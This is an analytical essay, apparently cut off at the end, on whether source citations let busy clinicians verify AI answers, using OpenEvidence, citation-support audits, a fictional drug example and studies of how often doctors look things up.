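# Whether source citations let busy users verify AI answers

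## What a citation on an AI answer is meant to do

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language now commonly cite sources. A citation here is a marker in the answer that points to a source offered as the basis for a claim, such as a journal article, a guideline or a web page. The makers of these systems, and many of the librarians and reviewers who recommend them, broadly agree that citations are useful because language models make mistakes, some of them fluent and plausible, and a user who can see where a claim came from can check it.

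In *OpenEvidence*, a review of an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions, Philip and Kurian (2026) wrote that the tool's citation links "allow users to verify information and reduce the risk of inaccurate information". The UMass Chan Medical School library tells readers that the same tool's references let them "quickly trace evidence back to the source". The medical publisher Medscape promises that its AI product "helps you find and validate evidence quickly".

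These statements imply that if a product provides links, its users check them. Verification here means opening a source, comparing it with the claim, and accepting or rejecting the claim on that basis. A link makes this possible, but whether people with little time do it, and do it well enough to catch errors, is a separate question.

### How a cited answer comes about

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting one likely word after another. Uri Alon, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Forbes, in a profile that OpenEvidence republished, that models tend to make mistakes when many different ways of continuing the text are equally probable. A model that works only from its training has no source document for what it writes. If a user asks for a source, it may produce a plausible title by the same process, and the result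 can be a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist.

In a typical retrieval-augmented generation system, a search program compares the question with a stored collection of documents and pulls out passages that seem relevant, before the model writes anything. A ranking program then sorts the passages, and the system places the best few in the model's input with the question. The model writes an answer from them, with markers that point back to the documents. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025), Jack Lindeman, an executive at OpenEvidence, says that the search finds the papers and guidelines and the system then adds "a layer of conversational fluency".

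Fabricated references should become rare when the markers point to documents the system has fetched. Much of the remaining risk is in the sentences, which the model still writes by predicting words. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that a sentence follows from the passage cited beside it. The model can drop a qualifier, merge two findings, or extend a result to people the researchers didn't study. The search can also miss a better paper. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) says that retrieval may improve access to sources and show where information came from, but cannot ensure that the evidence is relevant, current, correctly interpreted or sufficient for the claim.

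A list of search results contains only titles and snippets, so a user generally has to open a source to get an answer. When an AI gives a cited answer, the user already has the finding, and opening the source is an extra step that only makes them more or less confident in it.

A textbook reference is a closer comparison, because the claim also comes first and the source sits at the foot of the page. But a textbook has a named author, who should have read the source before citing it, and every reader gets the same text. If one reader finds that a reference does not support a sentence, the publisher can correct it for everybody. An AI system writes a new answer each time it is asked a question. In their library review *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) put the same question about cervical screening to the tool's long-report function twice, about a month apart, and received 13 references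 the first time and 23 the second. The corresponding article in UpToDate, a pre-appraised reference (one whose editors have already selected and judged the evidence), had 74 references and a list of authors with their disclosures, while the AI reports had no author list.

### OpenEvidence and its makers' account of its references

OpenEvidence, founded by Daniel Nadler, is the running example below. A clinician types a question in plain language, including patient details, into a search bar and gets a written summary with a linked reference list. Advertising pays for the service, which is free to verified health professionals in the United States and Canada. The company has content agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Cochrane and others. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes the platform's method as retrieval-augmented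 generation on curated sources. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* reported that it had 915,000 licensed US clinicians as users as of July 2026.

Bruce (2026) reported in September, in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, that OpenEvidence's Darwin model achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The score only measures whether the answers are correct, and a correct answer can still carry a citation that does not support it.

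Nadler described references as one of two defences against error in a 2025 podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company (*The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*). Training the retrieval and ranking models only on peer-reviewed literature was "more than half the battle". The rest was "allowing transparency and interrogation of the answer", which meant that a physician could follow a claim to its reference and read it. Travis Zack, the chief medical officer, told Healthcare Brew that clinicians get access to the papers so that they can fact-check responses, in line with the medical habit of "trust, but verify".

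According to Martyniuk and McNeil, Nadler has also called OpenEvidence a search engine and rejected the label "answer engine", arguing that sources accompany every query. I think that description misses the difference that matters for checking. Unlike a search engine, OpenEvidence lets users learn something without reading any of the sources.

OpenEvidence's publicity sometimes also treats citations as a reason for trust, whether or not anyone opens them. In a July 2026 release, the company wrote that clinicians' trust "flows from a simple principle", that every answer is sourced, cited and grounded in peer-reviewed literature. This competing account of what citations do needs a separate test.

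### Four questions, and one invented dose

Checking a source can mean checking whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is good evidence, and whether it applies to the patient being treated. A hypothetical case shows how a source can pass some of these checks and fail others.

A doctor is treating an 82-year-old woman for lingering nerve pain after shingles and asks an AI tool for the starting dose of tamzoril, a fictional painkiller. The answer has two sentences, both citing the same article. The first recommends 100 mg twice a day, a dose that relieved pain in most patients within two weeks. The second adds that older adults tolerate this dose well.

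A user can confirm that the source exists with one click, which opens a real journal article with the right authors and date.

*Does it support the claim?* The study supports the claim about the dose. The investigators gave 100 mg twice a day to 48 people, and 30 of them reported less pain after two weeks. The study doesn't support the remark about older adults, because the investigators enrolled nobody over 70 and reported nothing about age. To learn this, the doctor has to notice that the answer contains two claims and check each against the relevant passages. The unsupported remark might still be true, since another study could support it.

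*Is it good evidence?* It is not very good evidence, because all 48 patients took the drug and there was no comparison group. Pain after shingles often fades without treatment, so some of the 30 who improved might have done so anyway. Recognizing this takes appraisal, which means judging how strong evidence is and whether it applies to the case at hand. The reader also has to check the methods, because the sentence reporting the result is accurate but doesn't reveal that there was no comparison group.

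The study probably doesn't apply to this patient, and relying on it could do real harm. Tamzoril leaves the body through the kidneys, and the investigators admitted only people with normal kidney function. The patient's kidneys filter at about a third of the normal rate, so the same dose would build up in her blood. The doctor can learn from the article who was in the study, but the patient's kidney function is in her chart, and the doctor did not type it into the question.

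The dose recommendation therefore passes on existence and support but fails on quality and fit, while the remark about age already fails on support. A doctor who opened the article, found the 100 mg figure and stopped there would have checked the source in the ordinary sense, but could still have harmed the patient.

Colson and Ballard use a slightly different list. They treat factual truth as a separate target, because a claim can match its source and still be false. They also pair currency with locality, because a faithful summary of last year's guideline may be out of date or conflict with the local hospital's rules. Locality is a problem in the running case. Martyniuk and McNeil found that OpenEvidence often answers by default as if the practitioner were in the United States, so a Canadian has to ask for Canadian guidance.

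The distinctions also matter when reading research on these tools. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. This is encouraging evidence that the cited sources exist, but it leaves the other three questions open because they did not assess whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

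OpenEvidence has begun to do part of this work for the reader. An undated company note, *Why Was This Source Cited?*, describes labels that mark a reference as highly relevant, from a top journal, or new. These help a reader choose what to open, but a new article from a top journal can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. In July 2026, the company launched a more ambitious feature, EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. In announcing it, OpenEvidence (2026) acknowledged that AI systems summarising several sources "gloss over differences in the quality of those sources". According to Fierce Healthcare, an A requires the best study designs achievable for the question, a D rests on evidence such as case reports or preclinical data, and a U means that the system could not assign a grade.

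The tamzoril study would presumably be graded near the bottom, and seeing that grade would help a doctor. But the tool also produces the grade, so a doctor who relies on it is trusting the system whose answer was in doubt to judge the quality of the evidence. That may be sensible, but it isn't verification. The grade also doesn't establish whether the study applies to a particular patient. In its terms of use, OpenEvidence (2025) warned users against taking its content to show that a treatment is "safe, appropriate, or effective for a specific individual".

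### The argument in five premises

The claim that citations let users verify AI answers is really an argument, and it is easier to test with its steps written out.

1. The source exists and supports the claim.
2. The user has the time and the access to read it.
3. The user opens it.
4. The user can judge it.
5. What the user finds changes what the user accepts.

People who defend citations often do not separate two conclusions that depend on these premises. The weak conclusion is that someone could verify the answer, which requires a real source that bears on the claim and a person with the time and skill to read it. The strong conclusion is that busy users do verify answers, often enough and well enough to catch errors before acting on them. This requires all five premises to hold for the tool's actual users under the conditions in which they use it.

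In one sentence about citation links, Philip and Kurian draw both a weak conclusion and a stronger one. The weak one, that links "allow users to verify information", is hard to dispute. The stronger one, that links thereby "reduce the risk of inaccurate information", also requires users to follow them. The risk might also fall because a model that writes from retrieved papers may make fewer errors than one that writes from memory, but that would be a benefit of retrieval, and users would get it even if the tool hid every reference.

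The weak conclusion is useful. Because the citations are visible, Lotan and colleagues could audit nearly five thousand of them, and a hospital could reconstruct after an accident what a doctor had seen. For a textbook, the weak conclusion is enough for most purposes, since one expert's check protects all later readers. It is much less useful for an answer that the system composed a few seconds ago for one doctor, because the only person likely to check that answer before it affects a patient is the doctor who asked for it.

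How demanding is the strong conclusion? Suppose that an answer is wrong and that its source, properly read, would reveal the error. The chance that the user catches the error by reading the source is then a product:

P(caught) = P(time and access) × P(opens) × P(judges correctly) × P(changes what is accepted)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. P(opens), for instance, is the chance that a user with the time and access to read the source opens it. If every factor were 80 per cent, which is an invented and generous figure, users would catch about 41 per cent of such errors. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if users with time and access opened one source in ten, better training or better sources could not lift the catch rate above 10 per cent.

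That formula leaves out the premise that the cited source exists and supports the claim, because the premise affects users differently depending on whether they open the source. Checking is useful when a source fails to support its claim, since a user who opens it can discover the problem. A user who doesn't open it is misled, because the citation marker looks the same either way, so the premise matters most to people who never check it. A high rate of support therefore makes checking less necessary, while a low rate makes unopened citations more misleading.

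Defenders of citations can fairly reply that nobody needs to open every source, and nobody could with about 33 citations per prompt, as in the sample that Lotan and colleagues audited. A sensible doctor checks only when the answer is surprising or the stakes are high. Colson and Ballard similarly recommend that readers demand more evidence when the potential harm is greater or the guidance changes faster. With selective checking, the strong conclusion could hold even if users open fairly few sources, provided they open the right ones. Users can often tell in advance when the stakes are high, but they often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and the tamzoril answer would have struck most readers as unremarkable.

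### Why clinicians are a good test

Clinicians have strong reasons to check, since a wrong dose they order can injure somebody. They also have training that most users of AI systems lack, including instruction in evidence-based medicine and journal clubs in which students and doctors critique published studies. Researchers have studied for decades how clinicians look things up and how well they read what they find, so the premises about time and judgment can rest on evidence.

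The drug-dose example is also close to what clinicians ask. A JAMA study of 271 million questions put to OpenEvidence, summarised in the French-language blog post *OpenEvidence* (2026), found that 33.1 per cent concerned treatment and 13.9 per cent diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35 to 88 per cent of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, which somewhat weakens the advantage of training. A dermatologist who asks about a neurological drug knows how to read a trial but may not know which of its details matter.

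Lack of time is clinicians' biggest obstacle to checking citations. In TIME's *Daniel Nadler*, the tool's founder said that reading only the new evidence in the top ten journals would take a doctor nine hours a day. Nadler added in the Sequoia Capital interview that the detail a doctor needs is often several pages into a 30-page article. Both points explain why a tool that reads for the doctor is attractive, and also why checking its answers is difficult. A link spares the doctor the search, and opening one article takes far less time than keeping up with ten journals, but the doctor still has to find time to check.

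Access may be another obstacle. OpenEvidence has licences for journal content, but its users may not. Nadler says the free service was built for users such as doctors in small rural practices, who may have no subscription to the journal a citation links to. Colson and Ballard say verification requires access to sources as well as time, domain knowledge and search skill, and they concede that their full procedure may be impractical in urgent care.

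Clinicians have more motive and skill to check sources than most users but less time, which affects how well the results apply to other people. If trained doctors often misjudge the studies they open, the general public is unlikely to do better. But a student with more time might open sources that a busy doctor would skip.

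## Whether the cited source exists and supports the answer

Developers have nearly eliminated fabricated references from tools that fetch documents before answering. But answers still commonly include sentences that the cited source doesn't support. Estimates of how common these are vary so widely that a single figure means little unless readers know how it was measured.

### Fabricated references

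In spring 2024, librarians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center put 216 questions from clinicians to an in-house chat tool, which ran GPT-4 and answered from its training alone. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, rated 83.3 per cent of the answers correct, judging them against the librarians' own earlier summaries. The prompt didn't ask for references, but the model often supplied some. The team searched for the 162 references in a random sample of 66 answers and could confirm only 60 (37 per cent) as real.

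Tools that retrieve documents do far better. In their audit of OpenEvidence, Lotan and colleagues found no confirmed fabrication among 4,979 citations, and attribution errors in only three abstracts. As a rough rule, if researchers see no events in n independent trials, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.06 per cent. These citations weren't really independent, because many came from the same answer, but fabrication must be very rare in answers of this kind.

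A smaller study, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), compared five AI systems on questions that parents ask about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. In April 2025, the researchers put ten questions to the free web version of each system and asked for sources every time. Two reviewers then searched for each reference in PubMed and other databases. Separately, eight clinicians rated the safety of the same 50 answers without knowing which system had written them.

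| System | References | Verifiable | Fabricated | General mention of a guideline | "Severe" safety flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The reviewers classified any article they couldn't retrieve as fabricated, so some of the 22 may be real papers with badly garbled details. The few references not counted in the middle columns were partly verifiable or absent.

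OpenEvidence had the best references but the worst safety record. DeepSeek drew no severe flags, even though it fabricated a third of its references. The five flags against OpenEvidence concerned three answers. One recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a milder form of the condition, although European guidelines reserve that treatment for other cases. Another responded to a question about difficulty urinating after surgery with an academic list of possible causes, when the child might have needed emergency care. The third understated how long full recovery takes.

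The ranking of products deserves little weight because ten questions about one condition are a small sample, the versions tested are now old, and OpenEvidence is built for clinicians, not parents. By the same rule of thumb, even 47 real references out of 47 are compatible with a fabrication rate of up to 6 per cent. But the study shows that real references don't prevent dangerous advice. Kang and colleagues didn't check whether the references backed the advice, so the advice may have misrepresented good papers or accurately reflected unsuitable ones.

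### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure support with two fractions. Citation recall is the share of claims in an answer that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them.

Suppose that an AI tool writes four sentences about tamzoril, the fictional painkiller, and cites three articles.

| Sentence | Cited | Content of the cited articles |
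|---|---|---|
| Tamzoril relieved pain in most patients within two weeks. | Article A | 30 of 48 patients reported less pain after two weeks. |
| It also improves sleep and appetite. | Articles B and C | B reports better sleep, and C reports better appetite. |
| Older adults tolerate it well. | Article A | The investigators enrolled nobody over 70. |
| The drug leaves the body through the kidneys. | None | |

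The citations fully support the sentence about pain and the one about sleep and appetite, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent. The answer contains four citation markers. Article A supports the sentence about pain. Articles B and C each support half of the sentence about sleep and appetite and together support all of it, so both count. Article A is also cited for the sentence about older adults but does not support it. Precision is therefore 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent.

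If the tool's designers removed the marker from the sentence about older adults, precision would rise to 3 out of 3, but recall would stay at 50 per cent and the unsupported remark would still be in the answer. A tool can thus look precise by citing little. It can also raise recall by attaching every article it has to every sentence, but this lowers precision. Researchers therefore report both measures.

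Neither fraction measures truth or importance. The sentence about the kidneys is true but counts as a failure because no citation supports it. The remark about older adults could lead a doctor to harm an 82-year-old, but it counts the same as the remark about appetite.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) applied these measures to four commercial products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They sent 1,450 queries to each in February and March 2023, and 34 annotators judged the responses. A sentence counted as fully supported if an ordinary reader would accept it with "according to the cited pages" in front of it. The annotators expected support for every statement about the world, however obvious. Average recall was 51.5 per cent and average precision 74.5 per cent, close to the figures in the tamzoril example.

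Engines with higher citation precision also tended to give answers that seemed less helpful (a correlation of −0.96), though the audit covered only four engines. Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages. Copied text matches its source almost by definition, but it often doesn't answer the question.

### Measurements from 2026

The largest recent health audit examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 24,060 statements. About half of the statements had a citation that the team could check. HallOumi, a program that compares a statement with a document, classified 47.1 per cent of these as supported.

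The classifier, HallOumi, was too strict. It classified 54 per cent of a sample of 100 statements as supported, while human coders found support for 67 per cent. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the checkable statements (confidence interval 45 to 69 per cent). In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's instruction to keep the child awake did not appear on any of the cited pages.

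These percentages cover only statements with citations, so they are higher than citation recall. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as failures gives a recall of about 33 per cent on the classifier's verdicts, or about 40 per cent after the correction. Both figures exclude about 2,600 statements that the team couldn't judge because a cited page was unreadable.

Overviews also lacked citations most often on high-risk questions, where a reader would most want them. On these questions, 17.6 per cent of overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4 per cent on low-risk questions. This is partly because many of the test questions were longer than a typical search. Among shorter questions, overviews without citations were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

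Outside medicine, much of the recent work concerns deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 130 research queries and checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links opened and more than 80 per cent of pages were relevant. The share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

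The team calibrated an AI judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, then used it to decide whether a page supported a claim. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left the judge uncertain. The team also treated a marker at the end of a passage as citing all the uncited sentences before it. That is a reasonable reading of how models cite, but it may test a page against sentences the marker wasn't meant to cover. Both the failure rule and this treatment of markers push the scores down.

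Other benchmarks give higher figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on 100 PhD-level tasks ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. But the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity.

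The spread from 39 to 94 per cent partly reflects real differences between systems, but much of it probably comes from differences in the questions and judges. Agnoli and colleagues note that another team, using simpler, non-medical questions and a different AI judge, found only 11 per cent of claims in AI Overviews unsupported. In their own sample, switching from software to human judges changed the result by 13 points for the same statements. A vendor's claim of "95 per cent citation accuracy" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor explains what was judged and by whom.

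Comparisons within a single study are safer. In one, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls (steps such as a web search) an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, more than nine in ten links opened and led to relevant pages, but the agents got worse at reporting what was on them. The team suspects that a model confuses facts from different pages when it has to combine many of them.

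*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) offers a related explanation for systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. Most of the agents made many citation errors, but those that summarized a single document made few. If that holds more widely, a short answer based on one guideline may deserve more trust than a long synthesis with dozens of references. OpenEvidence's reference lists are long, so it would be worth testing whether support declines there too.

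### Misread sources in medical answers

Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, published in 2025, to check medical answers against their cited sources, statement by statement. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described an earlier version that covered 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Retrieval improved the results but did not eliminate unsupported statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, also concludes from SourceCheckup that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents.

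In one of the institute's examples, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction to treat a patient in cardiac arrest. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less current. Someone who opened that source would have found a real document about defibrillators, and would have had to notice that it never mentioned the monophasic type.

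The evidence on whether OpenEvidence's sources support its answers consists mostly of examples. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in the tool's dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply. According to *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin library blog, the team reviewed the literature on OpenEvidence and ran specific drug-therapy queries, paying attention to how the tool summarized its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

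A handful of chosen queries can show that such errors happen but not how often. The wrong dose still matters, because clinicians regard looking up drug doses as a safe use of the tool. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education centre, told Spichak in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, "For a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose, I'll use OpenEvidence."

The Wisconsin examples fit a wider pattern. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations, found no fabricated citations but found interpretive errors even where the citations were accurate. In the hypospadias study, OpenEvidence told parents about a reoperation rate of 51.8 per cent without saying that the figure came from complex repeat surgeries. A parent or doctor who searched the source for "51.8" would presumably have found the figure.

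Expert ratings of OpenEvidence's sources show how trustworthy the sources seemed, but not how many claims they support. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians rated OpenEvidence well above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on source quality and verifiability. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians. The 23 experts in the hypospadias study reached nearly the opposite verdict. They gave OpenEvidence a median of 2 out of 5 for source reliability and Gemini a 5, although only three of Gemini's 40 references were verifiable.

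### What a working link rules out

Fabricated references are easy to catch because anyone can paste a title into a search engine, and finding one fake is a good reason to distrust the rest of the answer. Retrieval eliminates fabricated references, so users lose this warning sign.

Suppose a tool without retrieval produces 100 citations, of which 40 are fabricated and 20 point to real papers that don't support the claim. Users can find 40 of the 60 bad citations by searching for the titles, which takes a few seconds each. Suppose that with retrieval, the tool produces only 25 bad citations, all to real papers. The answer is much better, with 35 fewer errors, but a title search no longer exposes any of them, and users can find them only by reading the papers.

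Measurements by Onweller and colleagues show that quick checks reveal little about whether current systems' citations support their claims. For GPT-5.4, the share of links that opened rounds to 100 per cent, so a user who saw a page load learned almost nothing about whether it supported the claim. Pages were relevant for 93.7 per cent of the model's citations and supported the claim for 47.7 per cent, so at most 47.7 ÷ 93.7, or about 51 per cent, of the citations with relevant pages had support. A user who checked that the link opened and skimmed the page to see whether it was on topic could therefore have raised their justified confidence from 48 to at most about 51 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, the same calculation gives a rise from 77 to at most about 80 per cent.

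Opening the link can mislead the doctor because it feels like verification. The doctor sees a respected journal, a plausible title and the right drug, but the error may be in a detail such as the population, the device or the dose. Experiments on users would be needed to show whether people notice such mismatches, but checking the answer has clearly become harder.

### The supporting source and the producing source

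A reader naturally takes a citation to show where the claim came from. Recall and precision measure only whether the cited page supports the claim, and a page can do so even if the system didn't use it to write the sentence.

A source can support an AI answer without having been used to write it, just as a student may write an essay from memory and then look for references that agree with it. Some methods add citations while the model writes, and others attach them after it has finished. Even when a system puts documents in the model's input first, the model can still write a sentence from its training.

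Agnoli and colleagues found indirect signs of this in Google's overviews. They scored each answer against criteria that physicians had written for that question, and the scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the cited pages supported the answer. Overviews without citations scored 40.4 per cent on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2 per cent. If the model had relied on the cited pages and those pages were sound, we would expect better-supported answers to score higher.

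The paper offers several explanations. The pages may have been outdated or inconsistent with medical consensus, the model may have answered mainly from its training, or the system may have looked for matching pages after writing the answer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper suggests comparing the model's answers with and without retrieval. For short questions, the correlation was positive but still very weak, at 0.06.

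A supporting source may be enough for a doctor who only wants to know whether a claim has backing, but it can mislead when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a tool recommends 100 mg of tamzoril from memory, then looks for a paper that agrees. It cites a study of 48 patients and passes over a larger trial in which the drug did no better than a placebo. The cited study fully supports the sentence, so citation recall and precision are perfect. The doctor can open the article and confirm the dose without learning that the tool was looking for agreement or that the larger trial exists.

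The doctor can't detect this kind of error by reading the cited source. They would have to run a separate search, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

### How often human authors misquote

It would be unfair to hold AI tools to a standard that medical journals don't meet. Since the 1980s, researchers have checked journal articles for quotation errors, where a reference doesn't support the author's claim. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9 per cent were wrong.

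About half of the errors, or 8.0 per cent of all quotations, were major, meaning that they seriously misrepresented the source. In one early example, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that didn't mention the condition. Minor errors are closer to slips, such as writing "42 patients" when the cited paper described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

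Ten years earlier, the same researchers had estimated a much higher total error rate of 25.4 per cent from 28 studies (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). The estimate has since fallen because of a change in method, not better scholarship. Some studies had counted references instead of quotations, which inflates the error rate because authors often cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new correction to the original 28 studies, the estimate dropped to 17.0 per cent. They found no sign of improvement over about four decades.

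Citation precision is the closest AI equivalent, because both measures assess whether a given citation supports the claim. About 25 per cent of citations from the four search engines of 2023 failed this test, compared with 17 per cent for human authors. Among the 2026 results, 94 per cent accuracy for Claude with search would be better than the journals' figure, but most of the models that Onweller and colleagues tested did much worse. None of these studies applied the same judges and definitions to both AI and human text, and the human figure includes minor errors and citations of a review instead of the original study. The results suggest that the best AI systems may be about as reliable as journal authors on this point, and that many others are not. Citation recall can't be compared with a human figure, because no study in the meta-analysis counted claims that needed a reference but lacked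 one.

References in medical articles written by people may never have guaranteed much either. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". Mogull adds that physicians and the public are less likely than specialists to spot citation errors.

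AI tools repeat these errors and add their own. A paper's introduction makes many claims about other papers, and a tool may repeat one and cite that paper instead of the original research. Suppose that the tool reports such claims correctly 90 per cent of the time, an invented figure, and that the paper quotes its own sources correctly 83 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the tool's claim matches the original research in about 75 per cent of cases. A doctor who opens the cited paper can catch the tool's mistakes. If the paper itself misquotes a source, however, its introduction will match the tool's answer, and the doctor would have to open that source to find the error.

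## How often clinicians look things up and how long they spend

To catch the errors described above, a doctor would have to read the cited papers, which takes time. In most studies of how clinicians look things up, done long before AI tools existed, clinicians never pursued about half of their questions, or more. When family doctors did look something up, their timed searches typically took a minute or two. That is enough to check one citation for a simple claim, but far too little to check every reference in a typical AI answer.

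### Family doctors in Iowa

*Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 1999) gives the most detailed timings. A researcher and a research nurse visited 103 family doctors in eastern Iowa between April 1996 and December 1997, spending two half-days with each. They wrote down the doctor's questions between patients and recorded which resources the doctor used and for how long. The doctors asked 1,101 questions and looked for answers to 399 of them (36 per cent) during the visits. They found answers to 318, or 80 per cent of those they pursued.

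The average search took 118 seconds, but the median was 60 seconds because some long searches raised the average. Only two questions in the study led to a formal literature search.

Among the common types of question, the doctors routinely looked up only drug doses. They spent an average of 74 seconds on prescribing questions and 153 seconds on other topics. The doctor in the tamzoril example is therefore asking the kind of question that doctors look up most reliably and spend less time on.

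The clinics typically booked a patient every 10 to 15 minutes. In 732 hours of observation, the doctors saw 2,467 patients, or one about every 18 minutes, including gaps. If each of the 399 searches took the average time, together they filled about 13 hours. That is 1.8 per cent of the observed time, or a little under four minutes per doctor per half-day.

When the doctors left a question alone, the most common reason they gave was that they felt they could make a reasonable decision from what they already knew (148 questions). Lack of time was a less common reason. They said they might return to another 123 questions, but nobody followed up to see whether they did.

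The study is old and covers only part of one state. The observer's presence may also have changed what the doctors asked, since some may have hidden gaps in their knowledge and others may have come up with questions to be helpful. The doctors relied mostly on books and colleagues. They consulted a computer only ten times, according to Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), a blog post by a family doctor in Pennsylvania.

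Six years later, Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2005), in *Answering physicians' clinical questions*, studied the obstacles that 48 generalist physicians met in answering their questions. The physicians asked 1,062 questions and pursued 585 of them (55 per cent). The reason they gave most often for not pursuing a question was doubt that an answer existed (52 questions, or 11 per cent of those not pursued). When they did search, the most common problem was that the resource they chose didn't contain the answer (153 questions, or 26 per cent of those pursued).

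The physicians in the 2005 study pursued more of their questions than those in the 1999 study, but answered a smaller share of the ones they pursued. They found no answer to 41 per cent of those questions, according to *Text summarization as a decision support aid*, a paper on software that condenses research abstracts. Overall, doctors answered a similar share of all their questions in both studies, 29 per cent in the 1999 study and about 33 per cent in the 2005 study.

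The physicians in the 2005 study also asked for comprehensive resources with bottom-line advice, help finding information quickly, and less uninterrupted prose. OpenEvidence now supplies something close to this. It gives a short answer to the exact question, which removes the obstacles these physicians described and helps explain why clinicians have adopted such tools so quickly. But physicians who want bottom-line advice and less prose seem unlikely to read the cited journal article.

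### Questions per patient

Small observational studies can mislead, so a pooled estimate is useful. Del Fiol and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care*, screened 21,710 records and included 72 studies. In 11 of these, researchers had interviewed clinicians briefly after each patient visit and collected 7,012 questions in total. Clinicians raised an average of 0.57 questions per patient, pursued 51 per cent of their questions, and found answers to 78 per cent of those they pursued. Multiplying these figures gives the number of searches and answers per patient:

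0.57 questions × 0.51 pursued = 0.29 questions pursued per patient

0.29 questions pursued × 0.78 answered = 0.23 questions answered per patient

For every 100 patients, clinicians had 57 questions. They looked up 29, found answers to 23, and treated patients without answers to the other 34.

The result is approximate because it multiplies averages that each have a wide margin of error. Using the low end of all three confidence intervals gives 9 answered questions per 100 patients, and using the high end gives 45. The number of questions also varies by setting. Ely and colleagues noted in 1999 that earlier researchers had counted from 0.7 questions per 10 patients in a private office to 57.7 per 10 on a hospital teaching service.

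Del Fiol and colleagues also found that this picture had been fairly stable over time, although online references that could answer the questions had become widely available. Easier access had not led clinicians to pursue a noticeably larger share of their questions, so adding a link may not change their behaviour either. The main barriers were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed. The search for studies ended in May 2011, so it covers the arrival of PubMed and UpToDate but not of AI tools.

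### Searches with electronic references

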